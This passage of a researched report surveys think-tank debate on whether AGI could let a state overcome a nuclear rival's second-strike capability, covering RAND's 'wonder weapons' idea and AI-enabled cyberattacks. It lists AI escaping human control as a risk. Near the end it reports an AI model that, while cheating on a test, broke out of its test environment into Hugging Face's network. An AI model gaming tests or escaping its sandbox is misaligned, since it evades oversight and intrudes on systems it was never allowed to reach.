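# Think-tank assessments of AGI "wonder weapons" and military dominance over nuclear powers

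## What would a state need in order to dominate a nuclear-armed rival?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Since 2025, researchers at American national-security think tanks have asked whether the first state to build it could gain a decisive military advantage over a nuclear-armed rival. They usually have the United States and China in mind. Much of this work comes from RAND, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP).

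Authors in this field do not agree on what counts as AGI. RAND and the University of Pennsylvania jointly commissioned *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, whose editors let each contributor define the term. Most settled on a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above the human level, with some autonomy. The political scientist James Fearon, who wrote one of the chapters, uses a much broader definition that runs from present-day language models to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. He does so because others have made revolutionary military claims about every point on that range. A CNAS commentary, The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), argues that policy should stop revolving around AGI because the term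 has no clear definition.

### Surviving a first attack

A state that wanted to use AGI to dominate a nuclear power would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. To deter a rival is to persuade it not to act, by making the likely harm to it greater than the gain. Between nuclear powers, this depends much more on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack, than on the number of warheads a state owns in peacetime. Albert Wohlstetter drew this distinction in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* in 1958, writing that "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." A state could have as many bombers as its enemy and still fail to deter it if a surprise attack would catch them all on the ground.

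Survivability is the likelihood that enough nuclear weapons, and the means to order their use, will remain after an attack. States pursue it by basing their weapons in different ways.

Silos are reinforced underground shafts that hold long-range missiles. They do not move, and a rival can map them from space, so they are protected only by their concrete and their numbers. An attacker has to hit each one with an accurate warhead before the missile inside launches.

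Mobile launchers and bombers rely on movement instead. Russia and China mount missiles on large trucks that move often and hide under netting and bridges or in tunnels. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the United States has no such trucks because the public would not tolerate nuclear weapons on the highway. The United States does have bombers, which crews can hide or keep in the air during a crisis.

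Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and because radar barely penetrates seawater, searchers must rely mostly on sound. Britain's nuclear force is entirely submarine-based. The United States spreads its weapons across silos, bombers and submarines, known as the triad, so that a method that works against one leaves the other two intact.

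Missiles that survive an attack may sit idle if leaders cannot get a launch order to the crews. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks and procedures by which leaders learn of an attack and order a nuclear response. In a paper for *On the Horizon* (2025), a CSIS collection by Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, MIT doctoral student Andrew Fishberg divides NC3 into five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decisionmaking, force direction and force management. Roughly, satellites and radars detect a launch, staff prepare options, a leader chooses one, and the order travels to the crews, while other parts of the system keep the weapons and their operators ready.

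### The routes around retaliation

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that a state could escape retaliation by destroying the rival's weapons, blocking the orders to use them, or intercepting what the rival launches.

A "splendid first strike" destroys or disables all of a rival's means of nuclear retaliation. The attacker has to locate every submarine, mobile launcher, silo and bomber and hit them all at nearly the same time, because any crew that gets a warning may fire or move.

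Disabling a rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) looks easier than destroying its weapons, because the attacker would not need to find a single submarine. But the effect is temporary, since engineers repair networks and commanders find other ways to reach their crews. Fearon therefore treats an attack on command links as a way to gain time, which the attacker would have to use to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government that owns them.

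Interception means leaving the rival's forces intact and using missile defence to stop whatever they launch. The defence has to work on its first real use, against an enemy who has chosen when and how to attack.

A planner would probably combine the three, but even a very good combination can fall short. If a rival has 300 warheads and a first strike destroys 95 percent of them, 15 are left. If missile defences then stop four out of every five of those, three still get through, and each can destroy the centre of a large city. The attacker could therefore lose three cities in a war it chose to start, even though the operation succeeded by most military standards.

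The attacker would find it even harder to be confident of success. If the rival has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest, the chance of destroying all of them is about 37 percent (0.99^100). In practice the outcomes would not be independent. One intelligence breakthrough might expose the whole force, and one mistaken assumption about decoys might spare a dozen launchers together. This makes the odds harder to calculate, and a leader would have to rely on them when deciding whether to attack.

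Partial success may be worthless to the attacker. Winter-Levy wrote that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and concluded that if even one submarine escaped, the attacker would probably not achieve any meaningful victory. That conclusion would hold even if the submarine carried only 20. Partial success does have some value to a leader who is convinced that nuclear war is about to begin anyway, and who may prefer to lose three cities rather than thirty. Fearon thinks this kind of mutual fear, in an intense crisis, is a more likely cause of a first strike than a premeditated bid for advantage.

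### Why wealth and armies buy little

Most analysts who doubt that AGI will bring dominance start from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 account of how nuclear weapons changed war, or something close to it. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling observed that armies used to stand between an enemy and the people behind them. In the First World War, the Allies could not inflict decisive suffering on German civilians until they could defeat the German army. In the Second, bombers and rockets flew over the armies, but their conventional explosives did too little damage to decide the outcome in Europe. With nuclear weapons, Schelling wrote, "Victory is no longer a prerequisite for hurting the enemy." A country whose army is collapsing can still destroy the victor's cities.

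Schelling's argument holds only for states with a secure second strike, meaning forces that can survive a surprise attack and retaliate. If an enemy can destroy a state's nuclear weapons first, those weapons guarantee nothing. Two gunfighters in a Western town can each kill the other, but only the slower one dies. Schelling thought that vulnerable nuclear weapons could even be ideal for starting a war. AGI matters to his argument because it might enable a state to wipe out a rival's forces in a first strike.

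Fearon illustrates the change with North Korea. South Korea has more than twice as many people, the United States about 14 times as many and China roughly 50 times as many, and North Korea's economy is tiny beside any of theirs. Before 1945, a country in that position would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea's nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads and far more soldiers and tanks, but it has not been able to make the Kim family give up its weapons programme, let alone power. Fearon concludes that even if AGI produced enormous economic growth, the growth would not let AGI's owner conquer a nuclear-armed state.

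The North Korean case is weaker evidence than it looks, because nuclear weapons are one of several things that keep invaders out. As Fearon notes, Seoul is close enough to the border for a conventional missile barrage to devastate it. North Korea also has a treaty ally in China, and the regime lasted for more than half a century before its first nuclear test in 2006. Winter-Levy's example in the 80,000 Hours interview, the United States and Russia, avoids some of these complications. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far superior, yet the United States has no leverage over Russia on issues Russia cares about enough to raise the risk of nuclear escalation.

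Nuclear-armed states still come into conflict with each other. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side tended to win. He says a confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the prize may outbid a stronger opponent. A state with better armed forces might therefore still take marginal territory from a nuclear power, or win a dispute over something its rival values less, but it cannot safely threaten that rival's survival.

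Dominance means being able to make that threat. Anyone who claims that AGI would provide it has to show that AGI could open one of the routes around retaliation, or a combination of them, reliably enough for a leader to risk cities on the result. The route also has to stay open until the attack is over, while the rival moves its launchers, repairs its networks and builds new weapons. In February 2025, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND raised the possibility that AGI could suddenly produce "wonder weapons" of decisive effect. Fearon doubts that AGI could make a disarming strike dependable.

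### The four organisations

RAND began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and became an independent nonprofit two years later. It takes money from American and allied governments, foundations and private companies, and it does not advocate specific policies. Its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI writes for decision-makers in government and industry. In 2025, RAND paid for its AGI work with its own income and gifts from donors such as Open Philanthropy and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, both well-known funders of research on AI risk. RAND says donors do not influence its findings.

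Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in Washington in 2007 to inform national-security leaders in government, business and policy circles. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, CNAS reports a fiscal 2023 budget of $13.6 million, funded by donors, and it publicly names those who give $250 or more. It takes no institutional positions, so its authors speak only for themselves.

CSIS was founded in 1962 and is also in Washington. It lists individuals, private foundations, corporations and government agencies as its supporters under *Financial Information*. It writes for policymakers and takes no specific policy positions. Its authors vary widely. Graduate students and young professionals in a six-month training programme wrote the collection that includes Fishberg's paper.

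Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, set up SCSP in October 2021 as a private foundation under his Schmidt Innovation Fund. *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021) gives its purpose as making recommendations to strengthen American competitiveness. SCSP took over the mission of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Schmidt chaired. It also advocates for its own programme. In *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, Bajraktari asked senators on SCSP's behalf for $32 billion for non-defence AI research. SCSP's founding board included Flournoy and Robert Work, both former chief executives of CNAS.

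### What kind of document is it?

Think tanks publish several kinds of text, and some kinds support a claim about AGI better than others. A RAND research report presents the findings of a study and is peer reviewed before publication. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) is one such report, on a series of crisis exercises about AGI. Reviewers can catch a poor method or a conclusion that the exercises do not support, but their approval does not make an invented scenario evidence of what AGI will be able to do.

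RAND publishes opinion papers, which set out their authors' judgement, as "expert insights". The series includes the wonder-weapons paper, the volume with Fearon's chapter, and *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), by Predd, Baker and colleagues. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) apply to all its research products, but RAND attaches the words "rigorous peer review" to its research reports and describes expert insights simply as perspectives on policy issues. The editors of Fearon's volume edited the essays only lightly. That is no reason to discount Fearon, who lays out his reasoning in steps that a reader can test, but the RAND name on the cover adds less than it would to a research report.

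*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) is testimony given to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025. Mitre drew it from his earlier paper with Predd, and both make the same argument, so they should not count as separate support for the idea of wonder weapons.

SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* (January 2025) is an advocacy memo that opens with the objective to "Ensure U.S. domination of the AGI Presidency". It recommends several government AGI projects modelled on the Manhattan Project, as well as options for attacking AGI systems that a rival has turned against the United States. In the cover letter to *Seizing the Tech Future*, SCSP's chief executive presents this and the organisation's other memos to the incoming Trump administration as ideas for winning the AI competition. The memo is good evidence of what SCSP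 wanted the administration to do, but it does not discuss nuclear retaliation, so it is not evidence about whether AGI could overcome a nuclear deterrent.

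## What did RAND mean by AGI "wonder weapons"?

Mitre and Predd set out the idea of AGI wonder weapons in a RAND paper in February 2025, and Mitre took it to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee on 25 March. He heads RAND's division for global and emerging risks, and had earlier been executive director of the Pentagon's 2018 National Defense Strategy. He and Predd wrote for strategists and policymakers who have to plan before they know when AGI will arrive, or whether it will. They called its arrival plausible but its pace and consequences very uncertain, and listed five problems it could create for American national security:

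- AGI might suddenly make a wonder weapon possible, which would give its first owner a significant advantage.
- As governments and armed forces adopt AGI, it might shift the balance of global power.
- AGI might guide people without expertise through the steps of building dangerous weapons, including weapons of mass destruction.
- An AGI might escape human control and act in the world on its own account.
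- The race for AGI might raise tensions and lead to war, even if nobody yet has the weapons that everyone fears.

In a talk that June, Mitre warned that progress on one of these problems could make another worse. For instance, a government that rushes to get a wonder weapon first may take less care to control its AI and may frighten its rivals into attacking.

### A weapon with no known design

Mitre told the senators that AGI might bring a significant first-mover advantage through "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon". He gave an example but did not formally define the term. A weapon that emerged suddenly would leave rivals little time to copy it or find a defence. Mitre did not say whether a "decisive" weapon would decide a battle, a regional war or the whole contest between the United States and China.

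"Wonder weapons" translates *Wunderwaffen*, the term Nazi propaganda used for weapons it promised Germans. One of them, the V-2 rocket, killed thousands of people but did not change the outcome of the war.

Mitre and Predd had a more successful weapon in mind. Their paper compares the present with 1938, when German scientists split the atom. Fission showed physicists a clear path to a bomb, and the American government knew what it was trying to build when it began the Manhattan Project. Mitre and Predd saw no clear path from the AI models of early 2025 to a wonder weapon. Mitre repeated in June that no such tools existed. In a video that RAND published with the testimony, he asked the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" by giving military operators enough computing power to experiment with AI.

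Mitre gave the senators the example of a cyberattack. He asked them to imagine that a leading AI company announces a model that can do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. A state with that workforce could find flaws in an enemy's networks much faster than the enemy could repair them. It could then exploit the flaws all at once, in what Mitre called a "splendid first cyber strike", to knock out the enemy's means of cyberattack before the enemy could use them.

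Mitre's June talk also gave the example of a tool that accurately predicts the outcome of complex situations. The organisers' summary does not explain how this would work as a weapon, but a commander might use it to test thousands of war plans and choose one that it predicts will win. Fearon doubts that any AI could forecast a war this way, because the outcome depends on too many small interactions that nobody can observe. There are also no past wars of the same kind to check the forecasts against, so a general might not be able to tell an accurate tool from a misleading one.

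### Cyber retaliation is not nuclear retaliation

Mitre adapted the phrase "splendid first cyber strike" from the "splendid first strike" of nuclear strategy, but changed its meaning. A splendid first cyber strike "completely disables a retaliatory cyberstrike", so the victim loses only its ability to hit back through computer networks and may still have all its missiles and submarines.

If the United States carried out such a strike on China during a war over Taiwan, Chinese hackers could no longer shut down American ports or power stations, and American forces might gain an important advantage around the island. But China's leaders could still threaten Los Angeles with nuclear weapons. They might be more inclined to do so, because they would have lost one of their non-nuclear ways of hurting the United States. The strike would remove the nuclear threat only if it also disabled the systems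 that carry launch orders, and Mitre did not claim that it would.

The effects he described are also limited. He said that a first-mover advantage could disrupt the military balance "in key theaters" (regions where armed forces fight, such as the western Pacific), create proliferation risks and speed up the technological race. An advantage in those regions is much less than the power to threaten a nuclear-armed rival's survival. It also might not last, since proliferation and racing both involve other states getting the weapon or something like it.

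Mitre uses the word "nuclear" only once in his written testimony, when he compares the tension around AGI to the nuclear arms race. Neither his testimony nor the list of five problems says that a wonder weapon would stop a nuclear power from retaliating.

They do not rule it out either. Mitre offered the cyber strike as an example, and in June he said that wonder weapons could take many forms. A device that located every submarine in the ocean would count as one. This range makes the idea hard to test, because showing that one proposed weapon would fail does not show that all of them would, and Mitre and Predd gave no list of candidates to check.

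Readers have interpreted "wonder weapons" in different ways. The Washington Times (2025) placed the weapons in cyberspace in its coverage of the hearing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a paper from the AI community, cites Mitre and Predd for a much larger claim. It lists capabilities that could give one actor a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others. Among them are defences that would undermine mutually assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. The paper credits the list jointly to RAND and to *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The nuclear claim matches Aschenbrenner's statement that the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents", but it does not match Mitre's testimony. Citing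 RAND for it greatly overstates how confident Mitre and Predd were.

### A sudden weapon or a slow shift

Mitre and Predd's concerns about wonder weapons and about the balance of power rest on different ideas about how technology changes war. A wonder weapon benefits the state that gets it first. When Mitre explained to the senators how AGI might shift the balance of power, he said that adopting a new technology has historically mattered more than making the breakthrough first. He cited *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) by the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Britain, for example, pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies built the large carrier forces that fought for control of the Pacific.

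Mitre named some of the military balances that AGI could upset as armed forces adopt it, including those between hidden forces and the sensors used to find them, and between small numbers of precise weapons and large numbers of cheap ones. AGI could also change how much control a headquarters should leave to units in the field. A state could pull ahead over several years without a single decisive invention, by buying the right equipment, training its officers to use it and dropping methods that no longer worked.

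The summary of Mitre's June talk uses the phrase "decisive strategic advantage", but in connection with this broader shift. The first nation to successfully adopt and deploy AGI might gain such an advantage. Even this claim, the largest in Mitre's account, depends on a state putting AGI to use, which takes longer than inventing it.

The contest between hiders and finders also has a nuclear side that Mitre did not mention to the senators. If AGI gave finders a lasting advantage over submarines and mobile launchers, it could weaken a country's second-strike capability even if no one built a wonder weapon. The country would have time to respond to a slow change, for instance by building more submarines or better decoys, but it might not have time to respond to a sudden one.

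There are good reasons to expect AGI to change military power slowly. Fearon points out that if an AGI designed a drone swarm, engineers would still have to set up factories and production lines, and an army would then have to make thousands of decisions about how to organise and use the drones. He thinks neither a wonder weapon nor a shift in the balance of power is likely enough to justify an intensive arms race. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter in Kreps and colleagues, assumes that armed forces and governments will need more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it widely. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND expects superintelligence to come from "a thousand incremental steps" and considers the danger from weapons that disarm other nations "not so great".

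A cyber weapon could be an exception because it needs no factory. Once a program works, its owner can copy it in seconds and use it without training many crews. This may be why Mitre chose a cyber strike as his example. Horowitz's argument does not rule out such a case, but it means anyone who predicts one should explain why the usual delays would not apply.

### Mueller's list of what AGI is supposed to do

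Mueller states the nuclear claim openly, though not as his own view, in his RAND paper *Heeding the Risks of Geopolitical Instability in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (July 2025). The paper is mainly about whether leaders might attack a rival's AI programme to stop it from winning the race. They would consider this only if they thought losing would be terrible, so it matters what people have told them AGI can do. Mueller sorts the capabilities that advocates claim for AGI into four kinds, and he repeats the list in Kreps and colleagues.

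Advocates claim that AGI could give a state military and cyber capabilities that other states could not defend against. These capabilities would let it dominate a nuclear power only if they also destroyed or disabled that power's means of retaliation.

They also claim that AGI could provide strategic defences, which in Mueller's words would bring "invulnerability against enemy attack, particularly a large-scale nuclear strike." This bears directly on nuclear deterrence, because a state with a perfect shield could threaten a rival's survival without risking its own cities. Fearon calls the obstacles to such a defence even worse than those to a disarming strike.

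Another claim is that AGI would cause explosive economic growth and so change the distribution of power between states. Growth could pay for more weapons and research, including work on missile defence, but would not by itself protect the richer state from retaliation.

The last claim is that AGI could provide information-control tools powerful enough to "manipulate and reprogram adversary political systems." This could prevent retaliation by influencing the people who would have to order it. A government that had come to trust its enemy, or that could not agree on who was in charge, might never use its working weapons. Fearon accepts that highly effective mind control could overturn nuclear deterrence if one side got it first, but he thinks that if an enemy could do that, nuclear weapons might not be among a country's five worst problems.

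Mueller reported these claims without testing them, so his list is evidence only of what advocates have promised. It is still useful because it separates promises that people often combine. Expecting explosive growth from AGI is not by itself a reason to expect an impenetrable missile shield, although arguments for winning the race to AGI often include both.

### Planning for something that may never happen

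Mitre and Predd want the government to prepare for AGI, but they don't claim that wonder weapons are likely. In his testimony, Mitre said that AGI "might" enable one and gave no probability. RAND began its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which introduced the initiative's newsletter, Mitre and Predd said they treated AI that matches or exceeds human abilities as a "technically credible possibility". They argued that assuming otherwise would risk leaving the country "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives".

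Chorev and Predd (2025) defended the case for planning more fully in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in July 2025. They begin with three presidents whose plans were overturned by events. George W. Bush wanted to reduce America's global commitments until the attacks of 11 September 2001. Barack Obama wanted to turn away from the Middle East, but the Arab revolutions pulled him back. Joe Biden wanted a stable relationship with Moscow so that he could concentrate on China, and then Russia invaded Ukraine. Chorev and Predd say that policymakers could have foreseen many of the forces behind these events, but mostly failed to plan for the most difficult forms they might take. They argue that AI could be even more disruptive, so leaders should prepare now, whether they are optimistic or sceptical about it.

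The paper's advice is milder than its title. It calls for "humility and caution" in choosing between AI strategies, and for practical steps that reduce risks and make the United States more competitive, rather than for assuming that the worst will happen.

This history is selective, though, because it includes only shocks that happened. Governments also prepare for dangers that turn out to be imaginary, which can be expensive. In the late 1950s, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that it had only a few. By then the United States was already building a force that would grow to more than a thousand missiles, and the Soviet Union later built a huge force of its own.

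AGI also makes it unusually hard to define the worst case. Fearon compares some discussions of AGI to Calvinball, the *Calvin and Hobbes* game whose players make up the rules as they go. If a military planner proposes disconnecting nuclear command systems from outside networks, someone can answer that AGI will brainwash their operators. If people can assume that AGI has any power physics allows, no defence is enough. Fearon says that the only rational policy would then be to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build AGI first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.

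Fearon's objection is strongest against expensive or dangerous preparations. Cheap ones are much easier to justify. A $20 million contingency plan with a one in 50,000 chance of preventing a trillion-dollar disaster is worth its cost on average. An attack on a rival's data centres needs a much stronger justification, because it could start the war it was meant to prevent. Most of what Mitre requested alongside his testimony was cheap. He wanted officials to understand what AI companies were building, to experiment with the technology, and to have plans ready in case China pulled ahead or people lost control of an AI system.

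A problem arises when a possibility that justified a cheap plan becomes an assumption in arguments for something bigger. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both end up worse off. The paper then adds destabilising wonder weapons and the option of a preemptive strike. The model can help explain how governments might behave if they expected wonder weapons, but it isn't evidence that such weapons are likely, because it assumes them.

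Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a way to prepare for the worst without trying to win the AGI race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, however AGI develops. This would still be useful if a rival reached AGI first, and much of the money would be well spent even if no wonder weapon ever appeared.

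## Could an AGI cyberattack leave a rival unable to respond?

The cyber strike Mitre described to senators is the most concrete wonder weapon in RAND's work, so it is the easiest to test. An attacker with the million AI programmers in his scenario would need to find flaws in the software its rival depends on, break in and stay hidden. It would then have to strike every important network at once and keep the rival from recovering until the attack had served its purpose.

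Few hackers need to do all of this. Security specialists often say that a defender must protect everything while an attacker needs to succeed only once, but a disabling strike must succeed against everything the rival could use to retaliate. A government that disables 99 of a rival's 100 hacking teams can still face retaliation from the last one.

### Why cyberattacks have decided so little

Cyberattacks played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, although many experts had expected a sweeping cyber offensive to be decisive. Withers (2025) attributes this to cyberattacks being "tactically fast but operationally slow" in *Tipping the Scales*, a CNAS report funded by Open Philanthropy. Malicious code runs in seconds, but a sophisticated operation can take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. A government therefore has to guess long in advance which networks it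 will want to disable, then break into them and keep its access. Much of that work is wasted when plans change.

RAND's Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, adds that attackers have struggled to predict what their operations will do and to work within complex secrecy rules. They have also had too few experts to carry out sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI to help mainly with this shortage.

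RAND's own experiments suggest that this shortage is already easing. In an earlier study, people with AI help did not do significantly better at hacking tasks and almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that by April 2026, AI agents had made these skills available to many more people, including those without special expertise.

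Mitre's million programmers would end the shortage. If an operation needs 5,000 hours of work, they could in principle finish 200 in an hour. But some steps cannot be hurried, since an intruder may have to wait for an administrator to log in or for the target to install an update. Extra programmers would also help less with predicting an attack's effects, because nobody has seen a great power's networks all fail at once.

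### CNAS's case that AI could favour attackers

Withers judges the balance between offence and defence mainly by how much each side has to spend to succeed. He writes about "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, rather than AGI. He finds that AI has helped defenders on balance, because it can monitor a huge network continuously and respond as fast as an automated attack. He describes three developments that could reverse this.

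One factor that could favor attackers is the rising cost of running the best models. Suppose a thorough AI search for flaws costs $1,000 per system. A defender with 10,000 systems would have to spend $10 million to check them all, while an attacker could pick ten promising ones and spend $10,000.

Withers also expects AI to automate the whole "kill chain", the stages from studying a target to damaging it. Governments could then prepare attacks when they needed them instead of months ahead. He thinks this may be the most destabilising change, because it would make cyberattacks more useful for supporting an invasion and leave people less time to calm a crisis.

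Finally, AI systems are unreliable, and attackers can put up with more failures than defenders can. A defensive system that wrongly shuts down a hospital's computers does serious harm, but an attacker whose tool fails can usually try somewhere else.

Automation would help a disabling strike more than any other development. But the arguments about cost and reliability apply better to an attacker who can choose easy targets and abandon failed attempts. A government trying to prevent all retaliation would have to search the rival's defences almost as widely as the rival does. A single failure could expose the plan or leave a dangerous unit working.

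Withers writes that the net advantage "is not predetermined" and depends partly on policy. He says he gave more space to the dangers because they would matter so much if they occurred, not necessarily because the evidence for them is stronger. In September 2025, he still called an AI that could carry out an entire attack alone "speculative".

### Finding the flaws

AI has since made software flaws much easier to find. The technology site Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-month. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number of exploited flaws rose to about 1,400, from 700 or fewer.

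Developers are also fixing vulnerabilities faster. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen the exploitation of vulnerabilities rise in line with their discovery.

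These figures are weak evidence of whether a state is preparing a disabling strike. A government planning one would save the flaws it found instead of reporting them, so they would not appear in public counts or leave victims for investigators to study. The share of flaws exploited could therefore stay low even if a state was building a large secret stock. Withers thinks public knowledge probably lags less behind secret capabilities in AI than it did with earlier information technologies, because private companies lead the field, but he does not claim that the lag has disappeared.

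Mass repair threatens governments' stocks of software flaws, because when a company fixes a flaw, every government that was saving it loses it. How much they lose depends on whether stronger AI systems find everything that weaker ones find, which Withers leaves open. If they do, the country with the best model could find and fix any flaw its rivals might use. Otherwise, a rival with a weaker model could still hold flaws that nobody else has noticed. Withers describes most modern software as "dense" with vulnerabilities, so many may remain even after 100,000 discoveries.

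A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of software flaws, including any that a rival has found and kept secret. In 2025, Withers noted that such proofs took so much expert labour that few people used them outside fields such as aviation and cryptography. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written machine-checkable security proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Proving the security of a single operating-system kernel, seL4, had once taken 20 person-years. Each proof covers only the property it states, though, and none would stop an intruder with a stolen password.

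### Getting in and staying hidden

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published strong evidence that AI can break into a hardened network without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was $168.

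That price weakens Withers's argument about cost, at least for networks of this size. A company could attack its own network every day for about $61,000 a year and find many of the routes an enemy would use. It would still have to close those routes, which often takes longer than finding them.

The network had no security team watching it, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI said the results did not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network. A disabling strike needs all of those abilities. AISI also called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", so models might achieve more with better tools or more spending.

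A disabling strike would have to be harder to detect than the real attacks of 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers worked faster and more cheaply, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools were noisy. The NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. Criminals can make money even if their victims notice them, so they have less reason than an intelligence agency to invest in stealth, and their noisy tools are weak evidence of what a government could do.

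Defenders have AI as well. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes how an AI model, trying to cheat on a test, broke out of its test environment and into the network of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the intrusion almost instantly with the help of its own AI agents.

An AI that cut preparation from months to a day would make a cyberattack much easier to hide. Suppose an attacker must hold secret access to 200 networks, and the defenders of each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of discovering it on any given day. The chance that nobody discovers anything is 82 percent over one day, 14 percent over ten days and practically zero over three months. One discovery might not ruin the whole operation, but it could if the attacker had used the same method everywhere.

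Hidden attackers often give themselves away by communicating. When Russian hackers compromised software made by SolarWinds, investigators learned how far the breach had spread partly by identifying and redirecting the attackers' messages. Withers suggests that an AI able to adapt by itself inside a network could do without such messages. Stuxnet, the code that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, worked with very little outside contact, but building it took years of intelligence collection and custom engineering.

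But a highly capable AI would be hard to smuggle into an isolated military network. A leading model takes up a few terabytes, by Withers's estimate, and needs powerful chips to run. An attacker would have to use a smaller and probably less capable model, take over suitable computers inside the network, or risk keeping a link to the outside.

### Striking everywhere at once

An attacker who controlled a popular software supplier's updates could disable many computers at once. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did this by accident in July 2024, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. But armed forces keep many of their most important systems on separate networks, which such an attack might not reach.

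Attackers can also lose control of the malicious software they release. Stuxnet spread beyond Iran despite its makers' precautions. NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread worldwide and caused more than $10 billion in damage. A strike broad enough to disable China could harm the attacker's own allies and companies.

Some of the rival's means of retaliation would be outside its territory. US intelligence agencies believe that Chinese hackers have already gained access to American infrastructure so that they can disrupt it in a crisis. Destroying every computer at the hackers' headquarters would not remove that access. A surviving hacker might be able to use it from a rented server in another country, so the United States would have to clean its own networks as well as attack China's.

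AI models that anyone can download would also make it easier for the victim to retaliate. KBY Technologies reports that these models trail the best ones by an estimated four to six months, and that the NCSC expects them to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. A small surviving team with such a model could look for weak civilian targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes many organisations that spend little on security because they assume attackers have no reason to bother with them. Better AI makes these organisations easier for both sides to attack.

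### Keeping the victim down

Networks can recover from very severe attacks. NotPetya wiped out most of the shipping company Maersk's computers, but the company rebuilt its network in about ten days. It could do this because a power cut in Ghana had knocked offline one server holding a copy of essential data. A country preparing for a disabling strike could deliberately keep many such copies offline.

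An attacker might try to turn automated defences against their owners. Withers gives the example of an AI system that isolates part of a network when it detects suspicious activity. Attackers who tricked the system could make it lock out the people trying to repair the damage. The more authority a country gives such systems, the more an attacker could gain by manipulating them.

A cyberattack that temporarily disables military networks might decide a battle without leaving the target unable to respond. If China's networks failed for three days during an invasion of Taiwan, ships might miss their supplies and commanders might lose track of their units. But missile crews could still fire under orders they already had, and officers could use radios or messengers. Withers warns that fast, automated cyberattacks could make a conventional first strike more attractive by offering this kind of temporary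 advantage.

### Using a lead to defend first

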